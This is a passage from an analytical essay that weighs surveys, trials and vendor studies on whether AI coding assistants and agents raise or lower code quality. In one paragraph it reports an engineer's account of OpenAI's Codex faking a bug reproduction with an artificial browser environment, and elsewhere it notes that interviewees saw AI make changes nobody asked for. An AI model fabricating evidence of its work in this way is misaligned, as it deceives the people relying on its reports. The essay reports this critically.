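Maintainability problems, which matter most to this argument, made up only 11.8% of instances, yet 19 of the 20 interviewees raised them. Duplicated or unneeded code appeared just 26 times, though half of the interviewees complained about it. In one conversation, a developer had to tell ChatGPT that it had rebuilt a component the project already contained. Duplication's low count is understandable because such code still runs, so few people write commit messages about it, whereas a call to a missing function usually fails at once and somebody has to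 fix it.

The survey by Jahan and colleagues asked about such problems directly and found many more. The most common complaint was overly complex code (68.6%), followed by code that was hard to maintain (46.0%) and duplicated code (43.1%). One respondent described an approval system, first written by AI, in which changing one value meant editing six places. All 20 interviewees had seen AI make changes that nobody asked for.

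The survey's wording probably inflated these numbers. All ten of its agree-or-disagree statements asserted a harm from AI, and respondents then ticked problems from a list. Responses were more even to its open questions, which asked for one good and one bad experience. Of 118 people who described AI helping, 46 mentioned refactoring and 36 better quality or maintainability. Of 109 who described it causing trouble, 33 mentioned rework and 26 code that was hard to maintain.

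Neither study counted how often people make the same mistakes unaided. Tufano and colleagues looked only for faults that someone had blamed on AI, and 8 of their 20 interviewees thought many of these resembled human faults. Three likened them to the work of junior developers. The mistake that a programmer pasted 24 times into a Linux driver is similar to the faults the studies list. The two studies show which faults to look for in AI-written code, but they can't show that it has more of them than human-written code.

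### Whether developers understand less of their code

Jahan and colleagues asked respondents about ten kinds of technical debt. Respondents worried most about harm to people's skills, learning and collaboration, which 73.0% agreed was a risk, and 64.2% reported a reduced understanding of generated code. In the interviews, 16 of 20 people had trouble recovering the reasons behind AI-written code, and 7 of them blamed missing comments or documentation. One said that code written with heavy AI use "basically belongs to no one anymore". Another had built a project in an unfamiliar technology and could check that it worked, but couldn't check the code itself.

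If this is right, the harm comes later, when something breaks and nobody knows why the code was written the way it was. One respondent's team spent two days debugging an AI-generated module before rewriting it from scratch.

Almost all of the same people also said AI had helped them learn new concepts, and 19 of the 20 interviewees said they tried to understand an unfamiliar task before delegating it. Jahan and colleagues acknowledge that such answers can't establish a change in ability. Long before AI, developers also struggled to work out why a departed colleague had written something, and the study has no figure for how often this happened. Loss of understanding is therefore plausible but largely unmeasured. Researchers could test for it by timing developers as they repair code they produced some months earlier, with or without AI.

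### Whether bad code breeds more of it

The last step in the argument is that an initial drop in quality leads to further decline. Harding worries about projects that accumulate five slightly different implementations of the same thing, leaving the next person or model to choose which to follow. Borg and CodeScene founder Adam Tornhill found that AI assistants raised the risk of defects by at least 30% when working on unhealthy code, according to CodeScene's *AI Coding Assistants Increase Defect Risk by 30% in Unhealthy Code* (2026). If AI also makes code less healthy, each round of changes would make the next one riskier. CodeScene sells the health scores behind this finding, but the claim is specific enough for others to test.

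Bowley, in *AI Is still making code worse*, raises the broader worry that future models could learn from worse code. Bowley suggests that AI companies probably pick training code by signs such as popularity and activity. The projects in the Cursor study had those signs, yet their code was getting more complex. Bowley presents this as a risk and has no measurements of it. Outsiders would find it hard to test without knowing what each model had trained on.

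GitClear's own figures offer a rough test of whether bad code leads to more bad code in a spiral. If it does, duplication should rise faster each year unless something holds it back. But in July 2026, Harding told LeadDev that duplication had not increased as much as before and that churn had risen "only somewhat". Better models and more careful developers may be masking the effect, but so far the figures look more like a step down in quality than an accelerating decline.

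## The view that AI raises average quality

People who think AI has improved average code quality usually start by arguing that the typical programmer was short of time, often half-trained in the language, and inclined to skip dull work such as handling errors and tidying up. Language models learned the usual way to do these things from huge numbers of examples, and they reproduce it without tiring. Agents also make it easy to do repairs that teams used to postpone for years. If a team's code gets worse anyway, people who hold this view tend to blame how the team uses the tools.

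Most people who hold this view are experienced engineers who use coding agents heavily, and some work for companies that sell agents. The programmer Simon Willison states the view most fully in *AI should help us produce better code*, a chapter he added in March 2026 to his online guide to working with coding agents.

### The weak human average

In June 2025 the programmer Thomas Ptacek published an essay criticizing colleagues who dismissed AI coding tools. Willison (2025) quoted his reply to complaints that models write boring, repetitive code: "How are you handling the chaos human developers turn out on a deadline?" Ptacek argues that whoever merges code has always had to read it and take responsibility for it, so a reviewer who can't cope with dull code from a model already had a problem before using one.

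The historical record gives him some support, since human projects varied so widely in fault density that a model writing merely competent code would have improved many of them. No one knows how hard the average human-written code was to change.

Willison also thinks that poor choices at the planning stage cause some of the worst technical debt, and that AI can help teams avoid them. Models suggest only solutions that are common in their training data, which he counts as an advantage because common technology is the most likely to work. Agents can also build prototypes quickly, so a team unsure whether a database can serve thousands of users at once can test it with a load simulated by an agent before committing to it.

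Consistent practice can still be bad practice, though. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu, an engineer who uses agents heavily, describes asking OpenAI's Codex in mid-2025 to find the commit that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent produced a convincing video of the feature working before one commit and failing after it. Luu checked by hand and found that the agent had set up an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. He thinks a company would fire a person for this, yet he found the tool useful enough to use it more. Bad practice by a popular model can affect more code than one hurried programmer's bad habits, because it can turn up in every project that uses the model.

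### The argument from cheap clean-up

In Willison's experience, much technical debt is simple but slow to fix. For example, an interface may have missed an important case, and fixing it means editing dozens of places. A team may have chosen a bad name early on that now appears throughout the code. Near-duplicate functions, like the country blocks in the repeated shipping function, may need combining, and a file may have grown to several thousand lines.

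An agent can do these jobs in the background on a separate branch and open a PR. The developer accepts the result, sends it back with instructions or throws it away. Willison thinks this work now takes so little effort that teams can adopt "a zero tolerance attitude to minor code smells and inconveniences". He considers shipping worse code with agents a choice.

Others extend the argument to finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that he had written no code by hand for eight months and that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. According to Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), Anthropic has several Claude agents with different perspectives review code together, and Cherny said "we catch pretty much every bug". Because he runs the product, his claim carries little weight without a count of the bugs that users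 found afterwards. Luu has built a more modest system at work, in which agents turn customer complaints into proposed fixes. People still review every fix, and so far they know of none for a bug that wasn't real.

### GitHub's trial of Copilot

The experiments cited for this view tested tools from before coding agents were in wide use. The best known is a randomised trial that GitHub, which sells Copilot, published in November 2024. GitHub recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and assigned them to work with Copilot or with no AI. Each wrote part of a web server for restaurant reviews, which GitHub checked with ten automated tests. It received 202 valid submissions, 104 written with Copilot and 98 without. The developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten tests.

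Twenty-five developers whose own code had passed every test then reviewed the submissions without knowing which had involved Copilot. They marked an average of 4.63 "code errors" per Copilot submission and 5.35 per other submission, in programs of about 85 lines. They also rated the Copilot code 2.5% to 4.2% higher for being readable, reliable, maintainable and concise, and were 5% more likely to approve it. All these differences were statistically significant.

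The word "errors" is misleading here, because GitHub used it for things that make code harder to understand, such as unclear names, overlong lines and missing documentation, and not for anything that stops a program from working. The Romanian developer Dan Cîmpianu made this objection, as reported in Computing's *Does GitHub's Copilot AI really "improve code quality"?*. He also thought that the task was simplistic and probably well covered in the model's training data, and that having participants review each other's work invited bias. He admitted that he was biased against AI hype. BlueOptima's *Debunking GitHub's Claims* (2024) also questioned the trial's objectivity, though BlueOptima is itself a vendor.

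GitHub's review numbers are also inconsistent, unless the reviewers saw only some of the submissions. GitHub says at least ten people reviewed each submission, which would take at least 2,020 reviews for 202 submissions, but it reports 1,293, or about six per submission.

GitHub doesn't seem to have answered its critics directly, but it added an editor's note saying that it had corrected a chart and removed an invalid submission, and that the test results were still significant. Those results are the strongest part of the trial, because automated tests don't depend on a reviewer's taste. The task was simple, but that limits the results less than Cîmpianu suggests, since a lot of ordinary programming is as routine as building a restaurant-review site. The results show that Copilot helped experienced developers get a small, familiar program right in 2024.

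GitHub suggested that developers in studies that found no improvement "may have lacked the opportunity or incentive to focus on quality". Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot Research Claims Code Quality Gains in Addition to Productivity* (2024) reported this explanation alongside GitClear's figures on churn. If GitHub is right, its trial measured Copilot's effect on people who had one small task and nothing else to ship, and developers in a busy office might see no gain.

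### The ANZ Bank experiment

The Australian bank ANZ published a controlled study of Copilot's effect on code quality nine months before GitHub published the trial it called the first. *The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-week experiment in June and July 2023 with more than 100 of the bank's engineers. In the last two weeks, half of them solved six short Python problems with Copilot while the other half worked without it but could still search the web. The groups then swapped for six more problems, so that each engineer's work with Copilot could be compared with their own work without it.

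Engineers reported spending 17.9 minutes per problem with Copilot and 31.0 without. SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, found fewer bugs and code smells in the code they wrote with Copilot, and both differences were statistically significant. That code also passed 12.86% more automated tests, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.060).

The quality results rest on only 17 matched pairs, and the result for bugs seems to rest on far fewer. The team's statistical test drops pairs with no difference, and its published values for bugs (a statistic of zero and a p-value of 0.033) suggest that only about five pairs differed, all in Copilot's favour. If Copilot had no effect, five differing pairs would all favour it about 3% of the time. Chatterjee and colleagues concede that the problems were too short for the scan to measure bugs reasonably, yet they conclude that code written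 with Copilot is less likely to break in production. The result for code smells is firmer, though it comes from exercises of a kind few bank engineers write at work.

Volunteers may also have been keener on the tool than their colleagues. After ANZ extended Copilot beyond the trial group, its chief technology officer, Tim Hogarth, who co-wrote the paper, said some teams benefited more than others. According to iTnews' *ANZ examines uneven benefits from AI-augmented coding*, the bank had not settled on a way to measure the tool's collective value.

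### What agents do when they refactor

A more recent study, *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025), measured how often AI agents clean up code. It examined 14,998 commits by agents, 89% of them by Codex, in 1,613 open-source Java projects. A detection program found 51,412 refactorings. The study counted a commit as deliberate refactoring if the program found at least one refactoring in it and its message matched a list of phrases. By this test, 26.1% of the commits were deliberate refactoring, but the true share is probably lower because the list includes everyday words such as "add" and "fix".

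In the commits that counted as refactoring, some changes simplified the code. Moderately deep changes, such as moving part of a long function into a new function, shortened the affected classes (units that group data with the functions that use it) by a median of about 15 lines. But the median change in the number of code smells was zero. The average number fell, so most of the reduction came from a small group of commits. Because the team measured each class separately, when an agent splits a large class in two, the original looks simpler even if the project as a whole doesn't.

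Removing duplication was the main motive in 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for people. This suggests that agents may not clean up their own code well, but the comparison is rough because a language model guessed the agents' motives from commit messages and PR titles, whereas the human figure came from an earlier study of developers at Microsoft.

AI doesn't have to refactor very well to match people. Horikawa and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 10% of refactorings by people removed a code smell and over 30% introduced a new one. They also cite a comparison in which 24.9% of pull requests written with an agent involved refactoring, against 14.9% of those written by people. This comparison is the most direct support for Willison's prediction that easier clean-up leads to more of it, although 45.1% of the agents' pull requests needed further fixes.

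Agents may still be choosing the easy jobs. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), a study of 438 PRs, no agent often improved maintainability or modularity. When maintainability did improve, the change usually left the project with less code. *SmellBench* (2026) planted code smells in clean code from real projects and asked agents to remove them. The best combination, the agent Qwen Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 50.34 for smell removal. Agents focused on local problems and missed those that spanned several files. Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

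Better instructions help agents improve code. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs twice, once on its own judgement and once with access to CodeScene's list of code smells and its CodeHealth score. A refactoring counted as effective if the program still passed its tests, which the agent couldn't see, and its CodeHealth score rose. With the feedback, the share of effective refactorings was 21 to 26 percentage points higher, and the agent restructured code instead of making cosmetic edits. It also used three to five times as many tokens, the chunks of text by which AI companies bill.

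The feedback helped only on code that was already fairly healthy. Below a score of 4.9 for C++ and 7.1 for Python, it made success less likely, because the agent attempted deeper changes and broke more programs. These would be the programs that most need cleaning. Hagatulah and colleagues used a small model that runs on a single graphics chip, so a stronger one might do better. But Borg works for CodeScene, and the study judged the agent by the same score the agent was trying to raise.

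### Whether cheap clean-up gets done

Willison's argument that clean-ups now take less time is incomplete, because agents have made new features faster to build too. Suppose a clean-up and a feature each used to take two days, so skipping the clean-up left time for one extra feature. If an agent now does either in an hour, skipping the clean-up still leaves time for one extra feature, and the temptation to skip it is as strong as before.

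Willison can reply that agents run in parallel, so a team can have both clean-up and new features. But someone still has to judge each PR, and if Cherny is right that review is now the bottleneck, the two compete for the same reviewers. Clean-up has one advantage, because refactoring shouldn't change what a program does, so a team with thorough tests can check much of it automatically. Teams without such tests, which probably have the messiest code, can't do this.

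The fall in moved lines that GitClear recorded suggests that many teams have taken the extra features, though GitClear had no control group. Luu has a similar impression. He thinks it takes less effort than ever to reach a given level of quality, yet software seems worse than ever to him, and he runs into more bugs in an ordinary week than he did a decade ago. This is only one engineer's experience, but he isn't hostile to agents and would happily ship their code without human review if the testing were good enough. He warns that at hundreds or thousands of PRs a day, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade".

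### Average authors and strict reviewers

Even if models write better code than the average programmer, the code that users get may not improve. Its quality also depended on reviewers, often the most experienced people on the team, who rejected bad changes. Suppose 40 of every 100 changes by human programmers had a serious flaw and reviewers caught three quarters of them, so 10 flawed changes got through. If only 25 of every 100 changes by a model have a serious flaw, but reviewers have so much more to read that they catch only half, then 12 or 13 get through and the shared code is worse.

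These numbers are invented, but Harding found that AI-assisted work got less review time per unit of output. Elsewhere in his guide, *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, Willison accepts that producing good code still takes significantly more effort than just producing code, and that the developer directing the agent carries "a substantial burden" in closing the gap. In the invented example, the model would need a flaw rate below 20 in 100 to offset the weaker review. Alternatively, having agents review the code, as Anthropic does, could raise the catch rate again if those reviewers are as good as Cherny thinks.

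## The views that it depends on the team, or that code quality matters less now

In the invented example of flawed changes, the quality of the code that reached users depended on how much the reviewers caught, which varies from team to team. Some people conclude that AI has no single effect on quality, because it makes well-run teams better and badly run teams worse. Others doubt that internal quality still matters as much. They argue that if machines write the code and will change it later, it makes little difference whether a person would call it well written.

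### AI as an amplifier

The best-known argument that AI's effect depends on the team comes from DORA, a research program that began with a 2013 study of how companies release software and joined Google Cloud in 2018. According to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), AI "magnifies the strengths of high-performing organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones".

This could happen through imitation. Viktor Farcic explains on DevOps Paradox that an agent asked to add a feature reads how the team already works and does the same. If the project has flaky tests, which pass or fail at random on unchanged code, the agent will write more of them. An agent asked to add Spain would probably write a fourth copy of the rules in the repeated shipping function, but it would add one entry in the table version.

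Teams also differ in how many changes they can handle. In the foreword to the 2025 report, Gene Kim, who worked on the 2013 study, describes a trial of generative AI at Adidas. Teams that could release their part of the software independently and got quick feedback raised their output by 20% to 30%. Teams whose work was closely tied to the company's central business system gained little or nothing. This is a weaker effect than amplification, since the second group didn't get worse, and it concerns output, not quality.

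### What DORA asked and found

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told GOTO that many were developers, but that product managers, team leads and chief technology officers also answered.

DORA measured instability by asking respondents for their change failure rate and for the percentage of their recent releases that were unplanned fixes for user-visible bugs. About 38% put their change failure rate above 16%, and only 17% put it at or below DX's 4% benchmark, so DORA and DX probably count failures differently.

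The measure of AI adoption also combined how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve problems. DORA wanted a score that didn't favour any job, but as a result, a product manager who uses AI for every email counts as a heavy adopter even if the team writes all its code by hand.

DORA then compared people who were alike in the other respects it had measured. Those with higher AI adoption reported higher throughput, meaning changes reached users faster and more often. They also reported better code, despite reporting more instability. Of the ten outcomes DORA studied, only individual effectiveness had a stronger link with AI than instability did. The 2024 survey linked a 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability, so the link with throughput reversed in a year but the link with instability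 did not.

All of these links are small. Harvey told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement", and DORA's chart shows none larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. A simple correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation between respondents, so most of the difference between stable and unstable teams has other causes.

DORA suspects that people see both better code and more failures because AI helps individual programmers, while failures come from the team's whole process, including larger batches of code that are harder to review. This fits the evidence on strained reviewers. Alternatively, people may judge code by how tidy it looks, and tidy code can still fail.

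### What a survey correlation can and cannot show

Suppose start-ups have a change failure rate of 15% and banks 5%, and AI makes no difference to either. If 80 of every 100 heavy AI users work at start-ups, and 80 of every 100 light users work at banks, heavy users will report an average of 13% and light users 7%. Someone who looked only at AI use would conclude that it nearly doubles the failure rate. DORA can adjust for differences like this only if it asked about them. It says in a footnote that this is why it now speaks of comparisons instead of effects, although it still writes in its summary that AI "improves" throughput.

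Some of the link between AI adoption and good code may also exist because people who have had good results with AI come to trust it, and trust is part of the adoption score. Cheerful respondents may rate everything highly, including their AI tools, their code and their own effectiveness. But they would also report fewer failures, so this bias can't explain the link between adoption and instability. That makes the instability result more believable than the one about code quality.

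The survey also dates from mid-2025, when 61% of respondents had never let AI work as an agent with little supervision. A year later, most professionals were using agents.

### Whether good practice protects teams

DORA tested the amplifier idea by looking for practices that changed the link between AI adoption and the outcomes. Seven of the 15 candidates did, including a clear company policy on AI, working in small batches, and good shared internal tools. The most striking was a focus on users. Higher AI adoption went with better team performance on teams that had this focus and worse performance on teams that lacked it. For the other six, teams without the practice mostly saw no clear benefit from AI.

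However, none of the interactions DORA describes for these seven practices involves instability. One involves code quality, where people whose AI tools could use the company's internal data reported a larger improvement. The survey therefore supports the claim that well-run teams get more out of AI, but not that they avoid the extra failures. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, goes beyond the data when he writes that AI often reduces stability "if your foundation isn't solid". Faros claims that quality fell just as much at organisations with good practices.

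Some people think the failures are acceptable. The Agile Admin, a blog, argues that companies gave up on bug-free code long ago and come out ahead financially by shipping more, even with some failures. DORA tested part of this argument by checking whether instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher, for example because teams could fix bugs faster. It found no sign of this, and instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

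### DORA's estimate of the return on AI

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) tries to put a price on the gains and failures, using the 2025 survey for its account of AI's effects. DORA expects productivity to follow a J-curve, dipping while people learn the tools, check generated code and adapt their testing, and then rising.

DORA's worked example is a company with 500 technical staff. Its first-year costs are $8.4 million, mainly from training and three months of 15% lower productivity. Its benefits are $11.6 million, a return of 39%, and about $11 million of them come from time developers save. DORA assumes that releases rise from 50 to 56 a year and the change failure rate from 5% to 6%. With four hours of downtime per failure at $100,000 an hour, the extra failures cost $344,000, about 3% of the benefits.

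DORA stresses that these inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. With the other inputs unchanged, a company that went from 500 releases a year to 560 would lose $3.44 million to extra failures, almost the whole first-year gain. The calculation also covers only one year, so it leaves out most of the cost of code that becomes harder to change.

DORA treats the rise in instability as part of the temporary dip. This is hard to reconcile with its own survey, where the median AI user had been using the tools for 16 months, far longer than the three-month dip in the example. New tools may keep restarting the learning period, but then it isn't clear what evidence would show that the instability was permanent.

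### A widening gap between teams

On the amplifier view, AI will widen the gap in quality between strong and weak teams, perhaps without changing the average, whereas pessimists expect quality to fall at most teams and optimists expect it to rise. For example, if strong teams cut their failure rate from 4% to 2% while an equal number of weak teams go from 12% to 14%, the average stays at 8% and the gap grows from 8 points to 12.

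To confirm that AI's effect depends on the team, we would need evidence that teams that were good before AI have improved while bad ones have got worse. A wider gap between them isn't enough. If AI raised every team's failure rate by half, strong teams would go from 4% to 6% and weak ones from 12% to 18%. The gap would widen from 8 points to 12, even though every team had got worse.

The clearest evidence so far of a widening gap between teams concerns speed. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* counted the automated build-and-test runs of teams that use the company's service. The top 5% of teams nearly doubled their daily runs in a year, from 6.8 to 13.4. The median team's runs rose 4%, and the bottom quarter had no measurable increase. These figures don't show how much of the difference AI caused, or whether the fast teams' code was good.

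### The case for code that nobody reads

Programmers once wrote machine code by hand. Now compilers generate it, and hardly anyone reads it or minds if it is repetitive. A team that ships AI-written code without reading it can defend the practice in the same way. Programmers developed short functions, clear names and rules against duplication because people forget things, change jobs and can hold only a little in mind at once. An agent can read a long function in seconds and find every copy of a duplicated rule with one search. If its change breaks something, the tests fail and it tries again. If the code becomes unworkable, another agent can rewrite it from the tests and a description of what it should do, so the team never has to fix the technical debt. On this view, the team should spend its effort on tests, monitoring and quick rollbacks, and judge the software only by how well it does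 its job.

The argument is strong for software with thorough tests and a short life, but agents differ from compilers in an important way. To change a compiled program, people edit the source code and compile it again. An agent asked for a new feature usually edits the code that earlier agents left behind, so the quality of that code can still make its work easier or harder. A team could avoid this by regenerating the whole program from its description each time. The description would then have to settle every detail that matters, and people would need to keep it clear and consistent, much as they used to do with code.

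Code size matters even when AI agents do the reading. DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026) warns of a vicious cycle in which agents produce larger codebases, later agents have more to read, and the cost of using AI rises. Duplicated code would add to that cost even if it never confused an agent.

### A test on 5,000 Python files

If agents don't need tidy code, they should change untidy code just as safely. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, using 5,000 Python programs that people had written for programming competitions. Each was 60 to 120 lines long and contained at least one code smell. Half were "healthy", with a CodeHealth score of 9 or more out of 10, and half scored lower. The researchers asked AI models to refactor each program, then ran the competition's tests and counted the program as broken if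 any test failed.

| Model or tool | Programs tried | Broke healthy code | Broke unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 (IBM) | 5,000 | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 5,000 | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | 5,000 | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 5,000 | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 5,000 | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
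| Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5 | 1,000 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The five mid-sized models, which the team could run on its own computers, all broke healthy code statistically significantly less often than unhealthy code, by 15% to 31% in relative terms. The differences for Sonnet and Claude Code were not statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't establish that better models no longer need healthy code. Sonnet broke healthy code 17% less often and Claude Code 27% less often, both within the range of the weaker models. The Claude Code comparison rests on only 45 broken programs, 19 healthy and 26 unhealthy, which is too few to be conclusive.

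The absolute benefit of healthy code did shrink, from about 15 fewer breakages per 100 programs with Gemma to about 1.4 fewer with Claude Code. If that trend continues, tidying code for agents will help less with each change, although a team whose agents make thousands of changes a month might still notice the benefit.

Claude Code broke few programs partly because its edits were cautious. It often only renamed variables and adjusted the layout, and among the programs it didn't break, the CodeHealth score stayed the same for 69% of the healthy ones and 61% of the unhealthy ones. On the other hand, Borg and colleagues didn't let it run commands, so it couldn't test its own work as agents normally do.

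CodeHealth was also a weak predictor of which programs would break. Simple models built from the CodeHealth score, the program's length and how predictable the text was to the AI model reached only 0.54 to 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CodeHealth was still the most useful of the three measures.

CodeScene, which employs Borg and Tornhill, reports a 30% rise in defect risk for unhealthy code. That figure probably comes from this experiment, and if so the claim is too strong. Breakages were at least 30% more common in unhealthy code for three of the five mid-sized models, but only 17% and 25% more common for the other two. The breakages were also failed tests in a refactoring exercise, not defects in a product.

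The exercise may understate how much code quality matters in larger projects. Each program was self-contained in one short file, so no model had to navigate a large codebase or notice that the same rule appeared in several places. Most of the "unhealthy" programs also scored only a little below 9, and old business software can be much worse.

### When readability stops predicting cost

If internal quality matters less now, files with low CodeHealth scores should gradually become no harder to maintain than files with high scores as agents take over maintenance. Researchers could check by following the same projects for several years and recording how much time and computing each change takes and what it breaks. Some measures might lose their value sooner than others. Unclear names may soon stop mattering to agents, but larger files will cost more to work on for as long as AI companies charge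 by the amount of text a model reads.

Both sides of the older dispute assume that code quality affects how much work it takes to change code. GitClear's duplication counts are alarming only if duplicated code takes more work to change, and Willison's clean-ups are worth doing only if tidy code takes less. Without that link, neither would be much evidence of whether software had become better or worse. For now, the link clearly holds for people and mid-sized models, but there is too little evidence to tell whether it holds for the strongest agents.

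## Which average is being compared

Two people can agree on what counts as a fault, study the same records and still disagree about whether AI has improved a team's code, because they divide the faults by different things. Suppose a team records a typical month before it adopts AI and another one afterwards:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes shipped | 100 | 200 |
| Lines shipped | 5,000 | 20,000 |
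| Defects | 5 | 12 |
| Defects per thousand lines | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Defects per change | 0.05 | 0.06 |

An analyst would be correct to report a 40% fall in defect density, a 20% rise in defects per change, and more than twice as many faults for support staff to deal with.

Defects rose 2.4-fold while the number of changes doubled, so defects per change rose by 20%. Defects per line fell by 40%, because the average change also grew from 50 lines to 100, which quadrupled the total number of lines. Neither changes nor lines are a good measure of how much the team achieved, since extra lines may be padding and a change can be anything from a new payment system to a corrected spelling. Defects per useful function delivered would be a fairer measure, and by that measure quality improved only if the team delivered more than 2.4 times as many useful functions. Function points are an attempt to count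 these.

In practice, the denominators have grown at even more different rates. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. They estimate that adopting completion tools and then agents multiplied the lines a developer changed by 17.3, pull requests by 2.5 and releases by only 1.3. With these increases, if a developer's defects rose fivefold, defects per line would fall by 71%, defects per pull request would double and defects per release would nearly quadruple. Demirer and colleagues concede that agents' wordier code may inflate the line count.

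### CodeRabbit's comparison

CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews pull requests (PRs). CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (December 2025) compares 320 open-source PRs co-authored by AI with 150 written by humans. The AI-assisted PRs averaged 10.83 issues, about 1.7 times the 6.45 in the human ones.

These are rates per PR, and neither that post nor CodeRabbit's press release mentions adjusting for length. If the AI-assisted PRs were 68% longer on average, they had no more issues per line than the human ones. The detailed methodology is in CodeRabbit's *State of the AI vs. Human Code Generation Report*, which the company sends to people who fill in a form.

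Estimates of how much longer AI-assisted PRs are vary widely. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 PRs by agents with 6,135 by people. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* used data from more than 500 companies. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) tracked PR length across all the organisations on its platform, and *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* compared two similar projects at one software house. The last column below shows what CodeRabbit's result would be if its PRs had differed in length by the proportion each source found.

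| Source | Length of PRs | Issues per line in AI-assisted PRs |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* | Median 90 lines for agents, 88 for people | 64% more |
| Jellyfish | 18% longer with AI | 42% more |
| Kodus | Median 73 lines in January 2025, 157 in May 2026 | 22% fewer |
| *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* | Average 232 lines before, 817 after | 52% fewer |

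The figures from Kodus and the software house are a poor guide here because they compare different periods or projects, not AI with human authors. The comparison of agents with people is closest to CodeRabbit's, and it suggests that length explains little of the gap. However, *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, found that agents made larger contributions than people. CodeRabbit also says that PRs with unusually many issues were much more common in the AI group, which is expected if some of those PRs were very long. The gap per line is therefore probably smaller than the gap per PR, though it may not disappear.

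CodeRabbit acknowledged that it couldn't confirm who had written each PR, and it assumed that PRs without signs of AI co-authorship were human. Any hidden AI use in the human group would make the two groups look more alike than they were. If a fifth of the "human" PRs were AI-assisted and had as many issues on average as the PRs labelled as AI, the true human average would be about 5.4 issues per PR and the ratio about 2. But developers whose PRs show signs of AI use may differ from others in experience or in the kind of work they give to AI, and CodeRabbit doesn't describe matching the PRs by project or task. These differences could raise or lower the ratio.

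Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that automated review, the product CodeRabbit sells, found the issues. CodeRabbit says its tool ranked first in Code Review Bench, a benchmark from the research lab Martian, with an F1 score of 51.2%. F1 combines the share of reported problems that are real with the share of real problems that the tool finds. A tool would get about this score if half of its reports were false alarms and it missed half of the real problems.

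Errors on that scale would matter less if they affected both groups equally, but the tool may be more sensitive to the habits of AI models. The largest gap was in readability, where AI-assisted PRs had more than three times as many issues, while logic and correctness issues were 75% more common. The severity labels are also hard to take literally. Help Net Security reports 240 "critical" issues per 100 human PRs and 341 per 100 AI-assisted ones. If "critical" had its usual meaning, the average human PR to an open-source project would contain more than two critical faults.

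The comparison is reasonable evidence that AI-assisted pull requests gave reviewers more to deal with in late 2025, but weak evidence that AI wrote worse code line for line. It provides no evidence about the faults that reached users, because the tool counted issues in proposed changes, and reviewers may have had some of those issues fixed or rejected some of the changes.

### When the authors change

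Average code quality can also fall while every group of programmers improves. Suppose that before AI, professionals write 90% of all lines, with 1.0 defects per thousand, and amateurs write the other 10%, with 4.0. The average is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.3. AI then lowers the rate to 0.8 for professionals and 3.0 for amateurs. But it also allows many more amateurs to write software, and their share of lines grows to 50%. The average is now 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.9.

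Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If the shares had stayed the same, the average defect rate would have fallen to 1.02, so the entire increase comes from the change in who writes the code. With these defect rates, the average rises once amateurs write more than about 23% of all lines. A study of professional teams would correctly find an improvement, while a study of all new code would correctly find a decline.

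Whether such a decline is bad depends on what the amateurs would have used otherwise. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a woman with a background in educational management and no software development experience built *ExcursiiScoala*, an app for managing school trips, by telling Google's AI Studio what she wanted. The tool made significant mistakes, and she had to test the app and get its bugs corrected. If the app has more faults than a professional would have left but replaces paper forms, it lowers the average quality of software without making the school worse off. If it replaces a sound commercial product, the school ends up with worse software.

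Some organisations seem to be replacing products. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had at least once decided not to buy software or a software feature because its staff could build the equivalent with coding agents. But in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, only 18.6% of those who build software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors, and 77.3% built small scripts. Most of this new code probably meets needs that no vendor served.

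### How much non-programmers write

Most figures on who makes software come from companies that sell tools to non-programmers. Emergent (2026), whose platform builds apps from descriptions, interviewed 300 operators of small businesses and says that a third of small-business owners have built their own software. Bitrix24, a business-software company, surveyed people who use AI to write programs. According to Российская газета's *Российские предприниматели начали писать софт без программистов* (2026), 44% were mainly entrepreneurs, 12% were managers and 19% were developers. Of the participants, 29% said they had started with no skill at all. Neither survey is likely to represent everyone who makes software, and a developer may write far more code than an entrepreneur with one app.

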